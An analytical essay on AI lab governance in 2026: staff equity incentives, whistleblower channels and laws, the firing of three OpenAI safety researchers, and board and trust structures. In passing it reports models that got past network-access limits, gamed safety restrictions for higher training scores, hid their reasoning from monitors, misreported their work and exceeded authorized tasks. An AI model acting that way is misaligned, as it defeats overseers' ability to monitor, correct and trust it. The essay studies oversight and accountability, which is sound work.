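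Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings do not show that Anthropic has rushed a test. But they make it hard for an executive to claim later that nobody foresaw the problem. An auditor can ask what the company did after writing each warning. Mowshowitz also found a passage claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to do the work of improving AI. An employee who wants to slow that work is therefore arguing against what the company has told its investors it must do.

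On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe and would not give in to business pressure. The company has some protection from investors who might object. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that, as a public benefit corporation, the company has to balance investors' financial interests against a public purpose. The founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust can choose most of the directors.

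These arrangements protect the company's leaders, but employees with shares can still see each morning how the share price has moved since its latest decision. Three former employees and two other people told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson said the company remained true to its vision. Rapid growth alone could explain the difficulty, and it is too soon after the flotation to tell what effect share trading will have.

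### Whether shares can make staff more careful

Equity also gives employees a reason to protect the company's reputation. Unlike a launch bonus, which is paid on the day of release whatever happens next, shares that vest over four years lose value if the model causes a scandal in the second year. An engineer who holds them therefore has a reason to fix a dangerous fault even when the launch team would prefer to ignore it. The founders' longer wait to sell should have a similar effect on them.

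Equity discourages only harm that the share price reflects. Suppose a risky launch has a 95% chance of raising the price by 10% and a 5% chance of lowering it by 60%. On average shareholders gain 6.5%, so they have a financial reason to go ahead. The calculation is the same whether the bad outcome injures nobody or kills thousands, provided the price falls by 60% either way. Equity should therefore discourage frequent embarrassing failures much better than rare disasters.

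Selling some of their shares can also make it easier for employees to dissent. An engineer with $10 million in the bank can lose $4 million of unvested equity and still live comfortably. On Anthropic's first trading day, insiders other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares, worth about $26 billion at the offer price, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Nobody outside the company yet knows how many they sold. If selling shares does make dissent easier, more employees should be willing to object openly after the next chance to sell, in early 2027. Some may retire instead, which would remove experienced critics without any public objection.

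The new wealth is also likely to be spread very unevenly. At least 82% of the people who worked at Anthropic in September 2026 had arrived since the end of 2024. Early employees have had the most time for cheap options to vest, and Nolan reports that most of them came from the AI safety community. They may now be wealthy enough to object, whereas most newcomers have yet to receive most of their equity. Such a lab could have a few outspoken veterans and a large majority who stay quiet, and an auditor who interviewed only the veterans would overestimate how willing staff are to object.

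Many employees also plan to give money away. Each founder has pledged 80% of their personal Anthropic equity to philanthropy, although they can revoke the pledge, according to the prospectus. Such plans should make personal luxury less of a motive. But people who expect to spend the money on malaria nets or AI safety research still want more of it, and they may find it easier to justify a hurried launch for that purpose than to buy themselves luxuries.

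### Rewarding safety work directly

Anthropic tries to find out how much money matters to applicants before hiring them. One applicant told Mills that an interviewer asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. A source told her that Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. The interview question probably puts off some people who care only about money. But some applicants spend thousands of dollars on interview coaching, and applicants can easily say they would accept a loss that may never happen. Anthropic also doesn't negotiate its pay offers, but that policy doesn't determine what it rewards employees for later.

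No frontier developer seems to have published a rule tying staff bonuses or promotions to carrying out its safety framework. The closest comparison is Microsoft's policy on cybersecurity. In April 2024 a US government review board criticised the company's security culture after hackers linked to China had broken into officials' email accounts. Microsoft then tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that from July 2024, security would determine a third of the individual-performance part of their bonuses. The company also added security to every employee's performance review.

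The policy is a real attempt to raise the reward for safety work, starting with the executives who set the deadlines. But the annual bonus is a small part of their pay. In the year before the rule took effect, Satya Nadella, the chief executive, asked for a smaller cash bonus because of the security failures, and the board cut it roughly in half, to about $5 million. His total pay still rose by more than 60%, to $79 million, mostly in shares. In the two-task model, the company had increased m, but b was still much larger.

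A lab that copied Microsoft would have to decide what to measure. It could reward a team for finding serious faults before release, but engineers might then leave faults in place to be found. Rewarding a low number of incidents would discourage people from reporting them. It might be better to have a panel from outside the product teams review a sample of each engineer's work, including any launch they tried to delay. This would be slower and more subjective than counting faults or incidents, but harder for engineers to manipulate.

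An outside auditor can learn a lot from past promotions. The auditor can ask for the written case behind each of the last twenty promotions to senior engineering grades, with names removed, and count how many mention a launch and how many mention a problem the person found or prevented. The auditor can also ask what happened to the last few people who held up a release. If none of them has been promoted since, their colleagues will have noticed, regardless of the company's written promotion criteria.

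## What staff can do when a commitment is not kept

Suppose the invented company promised to test every new model before release. An evaluator there notices that the post-training team made the model stronger after the tests ended, so customers are using a version that nobody tested. The evaluator can tell a manager, use a formal reporting channel, go to the board, refuse further work on the model, act with colleagues, go to a regulator or go public. Most people start with their manager. People further from the launch can judge the complaint more independently, but the company can more easily describe a report to them as a leak.

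### Managers and formal channels

A manager can order new tests the same day, and a good manager will want to know about the problem. Telling the manager carries little risk for the evaluator unless the manager is also responsible for the launch date, in which case the manager may do nothing. The evaluator should therefore put the complaint in writing, include the commitment, the two versions and the dates, and ask for a reply by a certain day. The written complaint will also help if the company later dismisses the evaluator, because someone who claims retaliation generally has to show that the employer knew about the complaint.

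Staff sometimes get partial results by arguing their case inside the company. In summer 2026 Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, complained that METR would not get enough access to investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team that worked with METR, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

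If the manager does nothing, the evaluator can use a formal channel. Anthropic set one up in version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, for reporting breaches of the policy. Staff could anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a report about the officer's conduct could go to members of the board. Anthropic promised to protect people who report, to investigate, and to document any correction. It also promised that its non-disparagement clauses would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns.

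Unusually, this procedure covers broken promises even when no law is involved. Its weakness is that the officer who receives the reports also runs the policy, so a report that the policy has failed is partly a complaint about the officer's own work. Version 3.0 rewrote the policy, and an auditor should check which of these promises are still in it. OpenAI has an anonymous "integrity hotline" and published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024.

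Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large frontier developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. The company must give the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation. It must also share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any officer or director whom the report accuses. If the evaluator reports in the first week of January and the company waits until the end of the quarter, the directors could learn about the untested model after customers have had it for almost three months.

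Anonymous reporting channels also protect staff less than they seem to. If only three people knew when the tests ended, the company can guess which of them made the report. An auditor should ask how many reports the channel received last year and how many led to changes. If a company with thousands of employees received none, staff probably don't trust the channel or haven't heard of it.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for much more in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted companies to:

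- drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent body
- let staff raise concerns with all of these and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- refrain from punishing staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

Companies have partly met the first two demands. The fourth is the most radical, because it would let an employee decide that the company's own process had failed. No frontier developer seems to have accepted it.

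### Going to the board

A report to the directors can achieve more than a report to a manager, because the directors can overrule the chief executive. But directors see little of the daily work and may ask the executives whether the complaint is right. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that the inquiry into Sam Altman's conduct, which ended in March 2024, gave employees no confidential way to share information with the investigators.

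Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team, took a security concern to the board and later lost his job. OpenAI dismissed him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. According to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, it was not clear at the time what information was involved. Aschenbrenner later said he had sent directors a memo about weak security, and that the company told him this was a major reason for his dismissal. By his account, the supposed leak was a planning document he had shared with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his departure.

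### Refusing the task

If an evaluator refuses to sign a misleading test report, someone else has to sign it. This can be enough to make a manager reconsider, and it leaves a record an auditor can find. The refusal fails if the replacement signs without asking why the first evaluator refused.

California's general labour law protects employees who refuse to take part in something that would break a state or federal law. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so this protection could cover an engineer who refuses to help violate a framework. No court seems to have decided this yet, so an engineer who relied on it would be taking a risk.

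Refusal is especially risky for foreign staff. Someone on an H-1B visa, the usual permit for skilled workers in the United States, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or leave. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, note that the main federal bill protects neither an employee's visa status nor the refusal of an unlawful order, and they recommend adding both protections.

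### Acting with colleagues

A company can dismiss one objector far more easily than 500, and a joint objection shows management that the concern is not just one person's. US labour law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, but it protects them much less when they protest about danger to the public, and it does not cover supervisors.

*Pacing the Frontier* is the biggest joint statement by lab employees so far. It appears to be the letter that Hindustan Times describes as calling for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. A copy of the signatures made by akrolsmir (2026) lists 1,134 people on July 28, 2026, including 267 who were anonymous. Anthropic had 533 signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Anthropic's total equaled about a tenth of its workforce that autumn.

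The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, so signing was very unlikely to be seen as defying management at those two companies. Yet almost a quarter of all signatories withheld their names. Some may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers, but others probably doubted that their executives' support would protect them.

A letter that executives also sign puts little pressure on them, because it asks governments and competitors to act and does not accuse any company of breaking a promise. The letter made it respectable to talk about slowing down, but there is little sign that it slowed anyone. In September Amodei published an essay in favour of pacing the industry, and many technology executives supported it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) reports that President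 Trump called the idea a "HOAX" and that Anthropic and OpenAI continued to train more powerful models. OpenAI did stop training its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, but only after one of them got past the limits on its network access.

Petitions with a narrower demand have had mixed results. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees opposed Project Maven, a contract to analyse military drone footage. Several resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In 2026 more than 600 Google employees asked the company to reject classified military work, but Google was among the eight companies whose agreements the Pentagon announced in May (Lau and Frame, 2026, *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The 2026 signatories were well under 1% of Google's staff, whereas 95% of OpenAI's employees signed the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return, and they threatened to leave. A safety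 petition would probably need a single demand that management can grant and a credible threat from people the company cannot quickly replace.

### Going to a regulator

A regulator can demand documents that an employee could not lawfully take home. In April 2025, according to Fortune, former OpenAI employees joined an appeal to the attorneys general of California and Delaware to halt the company's planned restructuring. They said it would remove both officials' power to protect the company's charitable purpose. The next month OpenAI said that its nonprofit parent would keep control after all, and cited its discussions with the two offices. Other people had also objected, so the change can't be credited to the former employees alone.

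Three sets of rules matter most for staff who want to report to the authorities. The third is still a bill.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive, for breaches of the AI Act | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status in late 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force for these breaches since August 2026 | Pending in Congress |
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
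| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's rules for developers | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI |
| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | The employer, national authorities or EU bodies, and in some cases the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a superior, or a colleague who can act |
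| Remedy | A lawsuit, with court orders and legal fees available | Set by national law, and the employer has to justify the dismissal | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

SB 53 protects staff who report that a developer has violated the law, and a large developer violates it by not following its published framework. The evaluator in the example could therefore report the untested release without proving that it is dangerous. However, SB 53 protects warnings of danger only at a "catastrophic" level, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) criticises this limit, and the criticism is fair for someone who sees a serious but smaller danger.

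The definition of a covered employee is a bigger problem. An evaluator clearly qualifies, but a pretraining engineer who happens to see the same two dates may not. The engineer could instead rely on California's general labour law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government or a superior. That law does not protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no rule, and most states have the same gap, with New York named as the exception by Sayidali and colleagues.

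An employee who sues under SB 53 has to show only that their report contributed to their dismissal. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This helps employees considerably, because companies rarely record that they dismissed someone for complaining.

The European Commission's AI Office opened an online channel in November 2025 through which people who work with a model provider can report breaches of the AI Act anonymously, in any official EU language. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report such breaches, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported. An employer that dismisses them has to prove it had other, proper reasons. American staff can use the channel too, because the Act applies to models sold in Europe wherever the developer built them. But a researcher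 in San Francisco who loses a job after using it may be unable to get the job back through a European court.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would apply across the United States. A dismissed employee would complain to the Secretary of Labor and could take the case to a jury trial if the Secretary did not issue a final decision within 180 days. An employment contract could not waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first.

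Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that one senator can block. His bill was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

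The bill's best feature is that it protects employees who warn about dangers that are not yet illegal. To be protected, however, an employee has to report a failure to "appropriately respond" to the danger. Gitau and colleagues expect employers to argue that any response, however cosmetic, was appropriate. They also note that staff of outside evaluation groups may have no protection against the lab they are testing, because the lab doesn't employ them.

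The bill also doesn't cover breaches of state law. CITP Blog's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* argues that the bill should cover a company's failure to follow its own safety procedures. As it stands, the bill would protect an evaluator who reported the untested release only if they reasonably believed that the company had broken federal law or had failed to deal properly with a substantial and specific danger. SB 53 is the better law for staff who can report only that the company broke a promise.

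The remedy could also fall far short of the loss. Suppose an engineer earns $500,000 a year, spends two years out of work and misses $4 million in shares that would have vested in that time. Double back pay on the salary would be $2 million, but the engineer would have lost $5 million. If a court counted the shares as pay, the award would be $10 million. Gitau and colleagues say the case law on unvested equity is unsettled, so an engineer deciding whether to report cannot know which award to expect.

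The Sarbanes-Oxley Act may also protect employees of a listed company who report securities or shareholder fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. Now that Anthropic is listed, the law might cover an employee who finds that the company misled investors about its safety tests, though probably not one who thinks the tests were honestly described but too weak.

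### Going public

Going public can work within days, but the employee gives up most legal protection. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects someone who goes straight to a newspaper. The EU directive protects an employee who goes public if an official report brought no proper action within a set time, usually three months, or if the public faces imminent danger.

The clearest success so far came in 2024, when OpenAI backed down over its exit agreements after Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign. The change was easy for OpenAI to make, and reporters had documents that proved the complaint.

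Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that more staff should object loudly, resign or speak out, because labs fear that their employees will conclude they work for the bad guys. His own recent example shows the limits of such pressure. Anthropic had privately circulated a draft federal law that would have made it hard for the government to halt dangerous training and would have overridden much state regulation. After heavy public criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about the states. Wiblin thinks it has still not given way on the main issue, which is whether states could stop a model themselves.

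Many employees talk to reporters anonymously. On November 24, 2026, Axios published a report about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, based on more than two dozen sources. The sources described tests in which the models had become difficult and at times impossible to control, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Some models had learned to get round safety restrictions to earn higher scores in training. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, some wanted to limit the models to uses such as scientific research, and others wanted all new training to stop. Some also feared that their leaders would put profit before safety.

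OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Six days earlier it had disclosed its September pause and said it now keeps training environments for its frontier models off the internet, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down even at a cost. It also said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *Stop training new models*.

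Neither reply, as reported, disputes that the models hid their reasoning, so that part of the story is fairly strong. The report is much weaker evidence of what most employees think, because the two dozen people who agreed to talk are a tiny, self-selected part of both workforces. It also doesn't identify a particular safety commitment that either company broke. Representative Greg Casar responded to the report by saying that the public deserved to hear from the employees directly. Under current law, though, many of them would be taking a serious risk by testifying about dangers that are not illegal.

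### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on AI safety at OpenAI and had helped write a 2025 paper on the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Staff can read this text to catch a model planning something it shouldn't. In the paper, they and co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta urged developers to preserve this ability.

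In summer 2026, people at several labs were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, drafted a proposal asking companies not to build them. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel with two dozen staff, including Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

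Meanwhile, Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's chat system and Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages automatically.

On September 1 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made the model more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", and OpenAI began a leak investigation within weeks. Its security team called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected that Greenblatt was behind the leak and wanted to read the researchers' Signal messages to him. They found that some of the researchers had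 set messages to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

The researchers say OpenAI gave them no written explanation, and the reasons they say they were told in person differ. Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says he was told he was speaking too much to outside safety groups. Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove that access almost a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

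All three researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Balesni believes it fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

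OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It also says there was a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they have described, but has not explained what it was. It says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access itself, so it is unclear what Wang is supposed to have done wrong.

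Wiblin finds the stated reasons weak, and thinks they were probably a pretext because OpenAI dismissed all three people at the same time but gave them different reasons. That inference goes too far, because one leak investigation can uncover different violations by different people, and a company might well hold the meetings together so that nobody could warn the others. OpenAI's silence is a stronger reason for suspicion. The company says it keeps employment matters private, but the three have already discussed the case publicly and complain that they never got the reasons in writing.

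The public still does not know what information the three allegedly mishandled, whether any of them was involved in the leak, or whether other employees who used Signal for work kept their jobs. OpenAI may have dismissed the three for real violations that it would have forgiven in less troublesome colleagues. An independent investigator could test this by reading the file, checking what Korbak's managers had told him about contact with METR, and comparing the outcomes for everyone the security team interviewed.

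SB 53 may not help the three much. It protects disclosures to recipients that include government authorities and superiors, but not to an outside evaluator such as METR. Balesni's conversations inside the company would be easier to defend, but he would have to link a design that hides a model's reasoning to a specific catastrophic danger.

Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that on October 8 the three published a letter to OpenAI's board and several of its oversight groups, including the Safety Advisory Group. They wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Korbak later said that colleagues had told them they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from people in a dispute with the company, though such fear would be unsurprising. An auditor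 could check for it by comparing how often staff contacted outside evaluators and raised concerns internally in the three months before the dismissals and the three months after.

Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the case as an excuse to stop working with METR, but that had not happened by the time of the Wall Street Journal's report. OpenAI announced that it had run a pilot with METR and Redwood researchers working inside the company, although METR said it had redacted some of the findings. A lab can thus continue to cooperate formally with outsiders while its employees become more cautious about what they tell those outsiders.

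### What a company can fairly keep secret

Labs have good reasons to control what their employees disclose. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the safeguards, and a published description of a gap in a bioweapon filter would help people get past it. A new design is very valuable to competitors, including careless ones. Pachocki worried that the publicity about Astra could start a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Hindustan Times reports that even Anthropic's agreement to give METR staff "employee-like access" excludes model architectures, because the company considers them especially likely to leak.

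Most evidence of a broken safety commitment is much less sensitive than a model's weights. To show that the invented company released an untested model, the evaluator needs only the dates of the last test and the release, the two version numbers, and the name of the person who approved the release. None of this helps anyone steal the model or build a weapon. It can embarrass the company or lower its share price, but investors and the public have a good claim to know about a broken promise. A confidentiality rule that covers these facts as strictly as the weights mostly protects management.

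The dispute over hidden reasoning is harder to resolve because the design itself may be dangerous. Outsiders can't judge how much of its ability to monitor the model a company will lose without knowing something about the design, but publishing it could lead every competitor to copy it. OpenAI could instead report how often monitors catch a planned violation in the old model and in the new one, and let a few outsiders examine the design under strict confidentiality.

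If the company alone decides what counts as sensitive, and does so only after the fact, an employee can remove every detail that seems risky and still lose their job over one that did not. In June 2026, it would have taken OpenAI very little effort to write a list of what staff can tell evaluators and through which app. The list would have protected Korbak if he had followed it, and would have given OpenAI a case it could explain in public if he had ignored it.

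## Boards, trusts and internal audit

Suppose the evaluator at the invented company has reported the untested model in writing, and a manager has passed the report up. What happens next depends on people the evaluator may never have met. An auditor can find out whether those people can act on the report, and whether they will, by asking:

1. To whom do the safety staff report?
2. Who signs off a release?
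3. Can anyone overrule a refusal, and does the company record it?
4. Does the board hear from staff without managers present?
5. Who appoints the board?

The auditor can get the reporting lines from an organisation chart, but the other answers usually require minutes, emails and interviews.

### Reporting lines and release decisions

At OpenAI, the safety staff answer to an executive who is also responsible for research. When Johannes Heidecke, its safety chief, left in July 2026, OpenAI put his department under Mia Glaese and made her vice president of research and safety, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*. Saachi Jain took over Heidecke's job, at first temporarily. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said merging safety with research would give safety engineers a say much earlier in development and launch decisions.

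Chen may be right, because someone in charge of both can stop a training run without negotiating with another department. But Glaese also has to weigh each delay against her own research goals, and she can now settle a dispute that two department heads might have taken to Altman. An auditor should ask whether Jain has ever appealed to someone above Glaese, and what happened.

OpenAI's leadership makes the final release decision on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. In its November 2026 account of the process, OpenAI wrote that the group "may" review safety determinations, with oversight from a board committee. Because this wording doesn't require any reviews, an auditor can't check whether OpenAI complied with it, but can ask for a list of recent determinations and mark the ones the group reviewed.

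At Anthropic, the policy in force until February 2026 left the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together, who had to share it with the board and the company's trust before going ahead. Two co-founders, Sam McCandlish and then Jared Kaplan, have served as Responsible Scaling Officer. A co-founder is hard to dismiss and so can object at less risk, but has also spent years building the company with the chief executive he would have to contradict. An auditor should check who has to approve a release under the current version and ask when the officer last refused one.

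Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework lists three internal councils that can review the company's plans once a model comes close to a dangerous capability: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Senior managers lead the two DeepMind councils, so they can bring expertise to a decision but little independence. Readers can't tell from the list which council makes the final decision, but the minutes of a launch on which the councils disagreed would show this.

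### Refusals that cost a company something

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has the clearest formal power to refuse a release. It belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices* reports that OpenAI gave the committee the power to delay launches in 2024. A year later, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made this power a condition of letting the company restructure. Delaware's terms let the committee halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit" it, as quoted in Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, told the Associated Press that its responsibilities go well beyond existential dangers (Fortune, 2025).

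The committee has used this power. In May 2026 Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, counts this testimony in the company's favour. Sworn testimony is better evidence than a press statement, but outsiders don't know when or why the committee caused these delays, or how long they lasted.

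The most visible refusal came on September 28, 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Jain said that anything to do with safety involves a trade-off, and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

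OpenAI gave something up by holding the model back. It had expected to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, and the announcement came just before its developer conference. But it also had commercial reasons for the decision, since few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misdescribes its work. After the Hugging Face attack, another accident that autumn would also have been unusually damaging to OpenAI. It would be stronger evidence if a company refused to release a dangerous model that customers would have loved.

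The public doesn't know who made the decision. Jain explained it to reporters, but neither Rai nor Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, identifies the person or committee responsible. This can't be one of the two delays Kolter described, because he testified four months earlier. If the SSC stopped the launch, a board committee overruled the business on a major product. If Glaese or Altman stopped it, the episode reflects well on the executives but doesn't show whether the committee would stop a launch. An auditor could determine who decided from the recommendation, the approval and the dates on both.

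In August, OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter security requirements had caused significant costs and delays to research. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Glaese as saying that people could not proceed with their workloads for "as long as it takes to get there". This is some evidence that she will put safety ahead of her research goals, at least after a public failure.

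OpenAI then made it easier for staff to stop a run themselves. On June 27, two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, its responders had linked suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". Under the August rules, when a monitor reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, whereas in June someone had to make the case for stopping. An auditor should ask for a log of these alerts, with the name of anyone who let a run continue past the 30-minute limit.

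### What the board hears

Directors can refuse a launch only if they know there is a problem. The SSC consists of part-time board members. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff to help them supervise the business, although the nonprofit has hired people to make grants. Without such staff, the committee depends on the company's executives to tell it what to look at.

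Those executives had several chances to inform the SSC between May and July 2026. A team at OpenAI noticed in May that agents on separate tasks were exchanging messages. The responders gave their advice in late June, the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and the company resumed the evaluations on July 7. The attack began four days later. Outsiders don't know whether anyone told the SSC about these events. The committee's agendas for those three months would show whether anyone did, and they would be among the most useful documents an auditor could request from OpenAI.

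Some staff reach directors, as Balesni did with his proposal on hidden reasoning, but writing to a director uninvited takes some confidence. A board can make this easier by choosing several evaluators itself every quarter and meeting them without executives in the room. The auditor should ask for the dates of these meetings and then ask the evaluators whether they felt free to speak.

The directors also have to understand what they hear. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, joined the Foundation's board and the SSC. He wrote in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at about 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. A director with his background can tell when a test is weak and is unlikely to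 accept a two-page summary, but he can't read thousands of transcripts himself. He also wrote that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but so far outsiders can verify very little of what his committee does.

Directors may also hesitate to act even when they have the facts. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who contributed to the Not For Private Gain report, worries that the committee's volunteers will face immense commercial pressure and may lack the will to use their power. Kolter's two delays are evidence against this, though perhaps not strong if the delays were short.

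### Who appoints the board

The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the business, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. An earlier update from Not For Private Gain says the Foundation is not the only party that can remove directors. The Foundation could presumably reappoint any removed director it wanted to keep.

The arrangement looks weaker because most of the Foundation's directors supervise a company they also help to direct. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website, counts 11 directors on the Foundation's board, and all but Kolter and Christiano also sit on the board of the business. When these nine make safety decisions for the business, they must by law consider only its mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI has not published what counts as a safety decision, so a director who wanted to consider revenue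 when deciding on a launch could perhaps classify the decision as something else.

Anthropic gives much of this role to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trustees choose new members. Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. The trust has the formal power to choose most of the directors, but Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* describes an arrangement in the IPO filing that gives the trust less control than that power suggests.

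| Seats | Who fills them | Limit on that choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | The trust | None described |
| 3 | Other shareholders | The founders have 50.1% of the votes |
| 1 | The trust nominates a candidate | A board committee, which the founders are expected to control, has to consent |

If the three directors chosen by the trust want to delay a model and the three chosen by shareholders want to release it, the seventh director decides. The trust can't remove that director without the committee's consent, and the founders can't replace them without the trust's nomination. Each side can therefore keep a seventh director it likes, but neither can install one alone. An auditor should find out who holds this seat and when their term ends.

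NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust also has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. Dismissing him would take four directors, and the trust can count on choosing only three. The founders' 50.1% is easier to use. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority of the seven founders, or four people, can direct how the whole block votes. Kaplan and McCandlish each have one of the seven votes. Other employees can hold a separate class of shares with votes on limited matters, and an auditor should check whether those matters ever include safety.

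This structure protects Anthropic's founders from outside investors very well, but it protects the public less well if the founders change their minds about safety. The trust could still put pressure on them, since three directors can ask questions, demand documents and resign publicly.

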